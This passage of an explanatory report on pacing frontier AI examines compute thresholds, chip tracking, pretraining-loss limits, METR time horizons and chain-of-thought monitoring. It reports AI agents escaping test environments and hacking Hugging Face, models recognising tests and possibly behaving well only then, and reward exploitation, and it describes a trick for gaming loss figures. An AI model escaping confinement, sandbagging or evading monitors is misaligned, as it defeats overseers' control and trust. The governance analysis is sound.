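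It is also unclear whether the totals include the computing a larger model uses to write training text for a smaller one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the EU counts it. SB 53 does not mention it. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁵. If regulators count only the smaller model's own training, that model is well below California's threshold, although it might do much of what the larger one can.

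In early 2025, being below the threshold seemed temporary. Anthropic told the business school professor Ethan Mollick, in an exchange the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. A year and a half later, most of Anthropic's new models were far more capable but still under 10²⁶ FLOP.

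Other companies may differ. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though he has no access to their figures. If so, a compute threshold is most likely to miss the developers with the best methods, whom a regulator would most want to watch.

SB 53 does not require developers to report how far below the threshold a model is, and companies normally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Lawmakers learned how many models the rule had missed because Anthropic chose to disclose the number, which McCandlish said put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

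### Would a lower threshold have caught the Hugging Face hack?

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributes this to the law's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers.

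The law's definition of harm could have excluded the hack anyway. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions. Lowering the compute threshold would have brought more models under the law, but officials might still not have received a report.

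OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

The Institute for Law & AI article defends thresholds as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It cites much the same advantages as Heim and Koessler, and adds that evaluators can test for the dangers they have thought of, but larger models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody expected. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold can pick out a model for further study before anyone knows what to test for.

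The article also suggests uses for compute measurements outside regulation. A court could consider how much compute a developer used when deciding whether it should have foreseen some harm. A developer that had used far more than anyone before would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to expect new abilities.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) criticizes compute thresholds. Cohere builds AI models, so it has an interest in the rules, but some of its criticisms have held up well. The paper compares these thresholds with ones that work, such as low birth weight in medicine, where researchers have established a clear relation between the number and the harm. For AI, the harm also depends on training data, safety work and how people use the model. Cohere warned that developers might adjust their training to stay below a threshold instead of reducing risk, and that models below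 it might be more capable than models above it.

One of Cohere's examples supports its argument, but much less strongly than the models' sizes suggest. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is only about five times as much.

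Cohere also wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators might neglect dangers that were already present. Developers have since passed 10²⁶, but the thresholds can still miss models that need further testing. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first filter because a second round of tests will clear harmless models, but a model that the filter misses never reaches the second round. McCandlish's disclosure therefore weakens the case for a 10²⁶ filter more than any number of harmless models above the threshold would.

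A lower threshold would help for a while. If methods improve threefold a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP offsets about two years of progress. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho considers most likely, it offsets one. Biden's original threshold dates from October 2023. At the threefold rate, a developer in December 2026 could already match what 10²⁶ FLOP would have produced then by using about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below even Anthropic's proposed threshold.

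How officials should adjust a computing-power threshold depends on what the rule is for. To follow the leading developers, they could raise it as training runs grow. To catch every model above a fixed level of danger, they would have to keep lowering it, and it would eventually cover universities and small companies. SB 53 mostly serves the first purpose, but it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and require further legislation.

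David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that this was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP he associated with leading models. Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure showed that some frontier models are less than ten times above 10²⁵. Lawmakers can address Sacks's concern about small companies fairly simply by combining a lower threshold with a revenue test like California's.

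California's technology department must now review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour definitions based on compute. A definition based on test results would track ability better, but a developer might not know whether it applied until the model was finished.

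Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, think SB 53 is valuable mainly because it produces evidence for later laws. They recommend that California improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out more ambitious recommendations, which are not yet law. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as at release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown.

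### Limiting compute

Reporting rules let developers train whatever they like. A compute cap would prohibit training above a certain size, or limit how much computing power a company can use for particular work. The California recommendations include a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company would record the chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data for every job on its chips, and publish totals for each type of work. In the paper's example, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

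This would cover the many experiments that never approach a training threshold, but it would also give the company a strong reason to mislabel its work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand such mislabelling, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Someone would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult when a technique makes a model both safer and more useful.

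A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also allows more of that research as companies buy more chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company whose total compute grew 3.3-fold could do as much capabilities research under the 20 per cent limit as it had before.

Peter Barnett (2025) found that even a strict cap on the size of experiments would leave room for a lot of progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations used to develop it and the speed of the hardware. He then examined which improvements researchers could still have developed under various caps.

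Researchers could still have found about half of the improvements under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A single H100 chip could perform that many operations in less than two months. Researchers could also have found about half under a limit of eight H100s at a time. Enforcing either limit would mean monitoring ordinary university laboratories.

Barnett's count gives all 36 improvements equal weight, so it does not show that half of the *progress* would still have happened under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes account for most of the gains. Researchers under a strict cap might never discover the value of a change that helps mainly in large models. Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding improvements had doubled every year, so a cap might affect future research more than it would have affected the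 innovations he studied.

However, the study may understate what researchers could do under a cap. They had no reason to use less compute when it was available, and some of the larger experiments could probably have been smaller. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### Tracking the chips

Governments could check a cap by keeping track of the chips that training needs. How many they would have to find depends on the limit. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer achieves 40 per cent of that, a 90-day training run would need roughly these numbers:

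| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 |

A project with 32,000 chips needs a large data centre, which would be hard to hide, but one with 320 could fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. Lowering a computing limit to keep up with better methods therefore makes it harder to enforce.

A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring some form of location check on advanced chips sold abroad. Such checks could expose smuggling, but they do not show what a chip is computing.

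In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that as well. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information to show how the model was trained. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and compare their records with the developer's account. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre had been used for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to draw a fair sample.

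They would also have to look well beyond the best-known AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and guesses that their AI laboratories use only about half of it. The rest is used for work such as recommending posts and serving cloud customers. A register that covered only AI developers would miss much of the hardware that a secret project could use.

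### Draft treaties

The most detailed proposals combine a cap on training compute, inspections and a register of chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

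At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster could not easily break the ban. But if the compute needed for an ability fell tenfold, the same cluster could reach it in six months instead of five years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. Barnett, who helped write it, had already shown why a cap would not be enough. Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because people can do some of it on paper or on a few ordinary computers.

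McCandlish's disclosure makes these plans look harder to carry out. BackslashN fears that monitoring compute will not contain the technology, and cites Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

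Nesov is less pessimistic, because what matters is the compute needed for *dangerous* abilities, which may exceed what most Claude models used. He supposes that the Fable 5.0 model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have cut the requirement threefold. Matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 32,000 H100s running for three months. Both assumptions are guesses, though Anthropic could settle the first by publishing how much compute each model used.

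Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections assumed training on thousands of specialised chips. A treaty limit of 10²⁵ operations would still fit that assumption, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require inspectors to look for hundreds of chips. Governments that wanted such a treaty would have an easier task if they registered chips while the most dangerous models still needed large data centres.

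## Can pretraining loss or capability tests set the pace of AI development?

Training compute is an input, so a threshold based on it can miss developers with unusually efficient methods. In November and December 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic debated using measurements of the models themselves for *pacing*, or limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based largely on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before any further training. Anthropic would give more weight to what finished models can do.

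### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model reads a line of computer code, "return total / count", as four tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
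|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| / | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| count | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 0.83. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 2.3, so the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.3 equally likely options. Most of the loss came from the division sign, to which the model gave a low probability.

Loss measures the result of pretraining, and compute is only one of the inputs. A limit on loss would still apply to a company whose excellent methods let it reach a low loss with little compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.) The warning-time model needed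 a separate estimate of how fast methods improve. Loss already reflects improvements in pretraining methods, though not improvements in later training.

Developers can also get a loss figure early. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is the main critic of using loss as a limit. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

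### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026. He argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to predict a huge amount of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. He therefore thinks progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities.

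overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Point on the scale | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

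A fall of 0.1 may be a large share of the loss that developers can still remove, even though the differences look small.

All the figures come from one fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company held out of training so that models could not memorise it. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

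A fall from 0.76 to the range that concerns Pachocki would take about three years at the old rate but five or six months at the new one, which leaves much less warning. METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At those rates, the same fall would take between three and eleven months.

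Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A forecaster who extended the old trend from there would have expected OpenAI to take about five years to reach a loss of 0.80, but the company got below that within a year.

### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to a passage from him quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

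On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would limit AI's ability relative to people and loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

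Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Compliance would be difficult to check using OpenAI's current figures because they depend on private code and on versions of its models from before later training, which the public normally cannot use. An inspector would need access to the code and to those versions.

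OpenAI says it once stopped without a shared rule, as Constantin also reports. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models. It says the pause set it back against its competitors. But this pause followed an incident, and a limit on pretraining loss is supposed to make companies stop before one happens.

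Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most damaging objection to the proposal as a warning system when he pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki largely accepts this, writing that he does not know what abilities the next range will bring and that companies may not be testing for them today. He replies that a general measure is useful *because* nobody knows what to test for. That is a good reason to investigate a model with an unusually low loss, but it does not help anyone choose between a limit of 0.75 and one of 0.70, which is the question of *M* again.

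### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he opposed relying on loss. His evidence includes the following OpenAI models, for which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and the scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. (A capability index is a single score that combines a model's results on many tests.)

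| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of its reinforcement learning. An agreement among companies never to go below a loss of 0.88 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher than GPT-4.5.

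Anthropic's models had the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan objects that loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, and that developers can change it through how they set up training or format the test. He also worries that a limit on loss would encourage companies to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The superpowers made a similar substitution when they put more warheads on each missile after agreeing to limit launchers. Reinforcement learning is a concern partly because a model can sometimes score well by exploiting mistakes in the grading.

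Kaplan proposes following several measures rather than one: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others, and continue to help outside evaluators audit its work. The company had already published some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

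These measures track danger more directly than loss does. Whether a model can evade monitoring matters more to safety than whether its perplexity is 2.1 or 2.0. But they are harder to define, and a developer can test for evasion only after it has a model that might be capable of it. Kaplan himself describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a solid science of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend).

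### How much would a limit on loss slow AI?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much models could still improve under a limit on pretraining loss. He calculated the loss of the base models (the versions before later training) behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its base model's loss and its own release date.

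According to the part of the formula that depends on release date, developers gained 6.9 points a year without lowering loss. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by roughly half at most. An ability that was two years away when the limit took effect would arrive in a little under four years, or between 2.7 and 5.7 years using Ivanov's interval. That delay could be very valuable to a regulator who needs an extra year. But companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more people and chips into everything else, so the abilities would arrive sooner than these figures imply.

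In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises another problem, which is that researchers continue to find better methods while their companies wait at the limit. Progress could then jump if someone steals those methods or the agreement ends. This resembles a hardware overhang, except that ideas accumulate instead of hardware. He would rather limit AI research directly, and he prefers compute caps to limits on what models can do.

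### Can different companies' losses be compared?

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability to a passage, so each has a total loss of 12. If the first company divides the passage into 12 tokens and the second divides it into 18, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.67. The second model appears much better, even though both predict the passage equally well.

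This could happen in practice. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to the limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. They are right about the adjustment, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models in the example the same score. Ivanov also used a measure that does not depend on how text is split into tokens.

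Choosing the text on which to measure loss is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code, so people can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. A shared limit would need a shared test text, which companies would have to keep out of their training data.

Even then, companies could raise their reported loss on purpose. A developer could make a model put 10 per cent of its probability on a symbol that never appears, and multiply its other probabilities by 0.9. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a loss of 0.70 would become about 0.80. The developer's software could discard the symbol when customers use the model, so they would notice no difference. In a simpler example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

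Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless someone sabotages it. An inspector who could examine the model would probably catch the unused-symbol trick, but a company that only reported a figure would be much harder to check.

### Did OpenAI's progress really accelerate?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly result from how the company measured it. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and newer models train more heavily on code than older ones did, so its models might have improved faster on this test than on other text. The company also acknowledges that its test set is small.

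Ivanov's data are somewhat reassuring about the choice to measure loss on code. He measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main finding hardly changed with the kind used. But he studied downloadable models, so this doesn't rule out an artefact in OpenAI's figures.

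Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they do not, the curve could hide some progress between those two models. But a change made in 2024 would not explain a fall that started in 2026.

More puzzling, the acceleration appears in the loss but not in the scores of finished models. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index changed trend at the corresponding time. In the table of OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points more. At that ratio, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, several times the recent pace. A ratio from two models is a rough guide at best, but the gap between the expected and recent pace is too wide to dismiss.

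On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, which is that models may also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example by trying one approach to a problem, noticing that it fails and starting again. That skill can raise test scores with little change in loss, and Pachocki agrees that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill until early 2026 and more from pretraining since. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and their note had less review than METR's usual reports.

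People also disagree about what caused the fall in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that people already knew enough to explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, and Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had spare compute that it could use as soon as pretraining worked again. On this account, the sudden fall came mostly from OpenAI using its accumulated research and spare compute, and it should slow once those run out.

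Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. If AI were speeding up pretraining research everywhere, one might expect a clearer break at Anthropic too. But data from two companies that measured loss on different text can't settle the question. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

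### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure of finished models is the *time horizon*. METR gives people a set of tasks and records how long each takes. It then has models attempt the tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model had about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long, not that it worked for nearly five hours.

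Time horizons are easy to understand because people know what a day's or a month's work is. Their growth has also been quite regular. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the horizons of more recent models doubled about every three and a half months, a roughly tenfold increase per year. Five doublings from Opus 4.5's horizon would bring it to about 155 hours, close to a month of full-time work. That would take almost three years at the older rate and about a year and a half at the newer one.

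*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far the starting point can be trusted by reanalysing the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. METR had used the average time of people who succeeded, which leaves out failed attempts. Including failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

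The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is encouraging for warning purposes, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the newer rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those people would have finished faster than typical workers, and the doubling time could be wrong.

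A larger difficulty is that the tasks are becoming too expensive to time. To time a month-long task, METR would have to pay several people for a month each. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, for which METR estimated how long people would need.

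The new tasks also include work that computers cannot grade. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are much better at coding and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so can easily use reinforcement learning. A horizon based mostly on tasks with checkable answers may overstate how close AI is to running a research project. It could also understate the danger in hacking, where success is easy to check.

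### What does a capability index show?

Epoch AI's ECI combines many tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. In the simplest version, the chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher, and 88 per cent when it is two units higher. Researchers can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

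The method also shows why a test eventually becomes useless. A model five units above a test's difficulty scores 99.3 per cent, and one seven units above scores 99.9 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions would hide. Researchers therefore have to keep adding harder tests quickly enough, or a large improvement may look like none.

An index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distance between them. The 73 and 88 per cent in the example depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A different shape could leave the models in the same order but change the gaps between them. IQ scores have the same problem, since going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

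A regulator who knows that one model scores 150 and the previous one scored 140 still can't tell from the index whether the next dangerous ability will appear at 155 or 200. To find out, she would have to compare scores with what people can do using the models, in hacking or biology for instance.

### The acceleration of 2024

Capability indices show that progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024, an important change that pretraining loss did not reflect. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, so the data cannot show which mattered most. One of the four measures it examined, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused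 on.

Progress in Anthropic's models later accelerated too, and people disagree about why. METR examined the company from the inside in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

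In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation. He notes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled as well. Each company accelerated once, by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

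If a new training method caused a one-time doubling in the rate of progress, progress should continue at the new rate. If AI's help with research caused the doubling, better models should speed up research further, and a forecast based on the current rate will underestimate future progress. The index scores so far are compatible with both explanations.

METR had evidence besides scores, including interviews and internal data on pretraining and reinforcement learning. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nostalgebraist's explanation therefore remains plausible to outsiders,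 though METR may have good reasons for its own explanation that it cannot publish.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests of finished models rely on a model behaving the same way during testing as in ordinary use. Recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their aims from tests of their abilities, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls.

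The problem is worst for safety tests, since a model that suspects it is being tested could behave well only during the test. It could also affect capability tests if a model had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, when a model has had little opportunity to learn such strategies. Loss is therefore a useful check when a finished model's scores are suspiciously low. But the "common limits" would still depend on tests of finished models, because companies would use those tests to show that their safeguards were good enough to go further.

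### Which measures lead, and which lag?

| Measure | When a developer can get it | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods and data |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, then measured during it | Reinforcement learning and long reasoning |
| Time horizon | Once a model can attempt tasks | Work that is hard to time or grade |
| Capability index | Once a model has taken many tests | The distance to a particular dangerous ability |
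| AI's effect on research speed | After AI has begun to affect the work | What is causing a change in speed |

Pretraining loss gives early warning of the abilities a model gains from pretraining, so a developer that sees an unusually low loss can prepare safeguards before reinforcement learning starts. It gives no early warning of reasoning abilities. A company that had waited for loss to fall would not have foreseen the abilities of o1 or o3, which became visible only in tests.

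Developers could recover some of the lead by testing models repeatedly during reinforcement learning instead of waiting until the end. They would then see an ability growing while they could still stop the run. Anthropic's first safety policy similarly scheduled tests at set increases in effective compute.

Outsiders get all of these figures later than developers do, sometimes so late that a leading measure becomes a lagging one. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until nine months later. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

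A limit could use loss and tests together. If a model's pretraining loss reached an agreed level, the company would have to notify a regulator and start a stricter schedule of tests. A dangerous test result would stop the run regardless of the loss. To catch another model like o1, the company would also have to test models with an unremarkable loss. The regulator would need the results within days, because at the rates METR measured in 2026, a nine-month delay could take up all the time between one of Pachocki's limits and the next.

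## Are AI systems that people can read easier to govern?

Pretraining loss and test scores show roughly how capable a model is, but not how it reaches its answers. Some researchers would therefore favour AI systems that people can read, meaning those whose steps an overseer can follow. Readability helps an overseer see what a system is doing now, though it may be little help in predicting when a more dangerous one will arrive.

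Readable reasoning makes one kind of measurement, the capability test, more trustworthy. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning can reveal that a test is faulty, for example because the model remembered the answer or realised it was being tested. Regulators who rely on capability tests would lose this check if models stopped writing their reasoning down.

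### Agents that reason in writing

A company can train one large AI model to do a complicated job and reward only the final result. Or it can build an agent from many calls to a language model, each handling a step that people understand, such as drafting a plan or checking a calculation. In 2023, supporters of the second approach argued that it was unusually safe because an overseer could inspect what passed between steps, and because the system could reach a given level of ability using weaker individual models.

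They also worried about a kind of overhang. If developers neglected agents while building ever larger models, a small later investment in agents could make AI much more capable all at once. One rough guess was that speeding up AI by a day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later. If a day of preparation is twice as valuable once AI is powerful, the half day gained later roughly makes up for the day lost now.

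Sceptics expected developers to rely instead on reinforcement learning across whole tasks, and since o1 developers largely have. But reasoning models still write out much of their work before they answer. A second AI system can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, and flag signs of misbehaviour.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. Models may tend to reason in writing, though training could change this, and on hard problems they may have to. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last must pass through the text. The text is usually understandable because the model learned to write by predicting human writing.

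The text a model writes as it reasons may leave out the incriminating part, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks involve actions that do need it, particularly those that require long planning. They warned that several ordinary decisions by developers could make the text less useful. Much more reinforcement learning could make the writing drift from normal language, and rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the reasoning less honest. New designs might let a model think at length without writing anything.

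### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Early measurements were reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The company built 13 evaluations. Some change something in the model's surroundings and test whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning why its behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.

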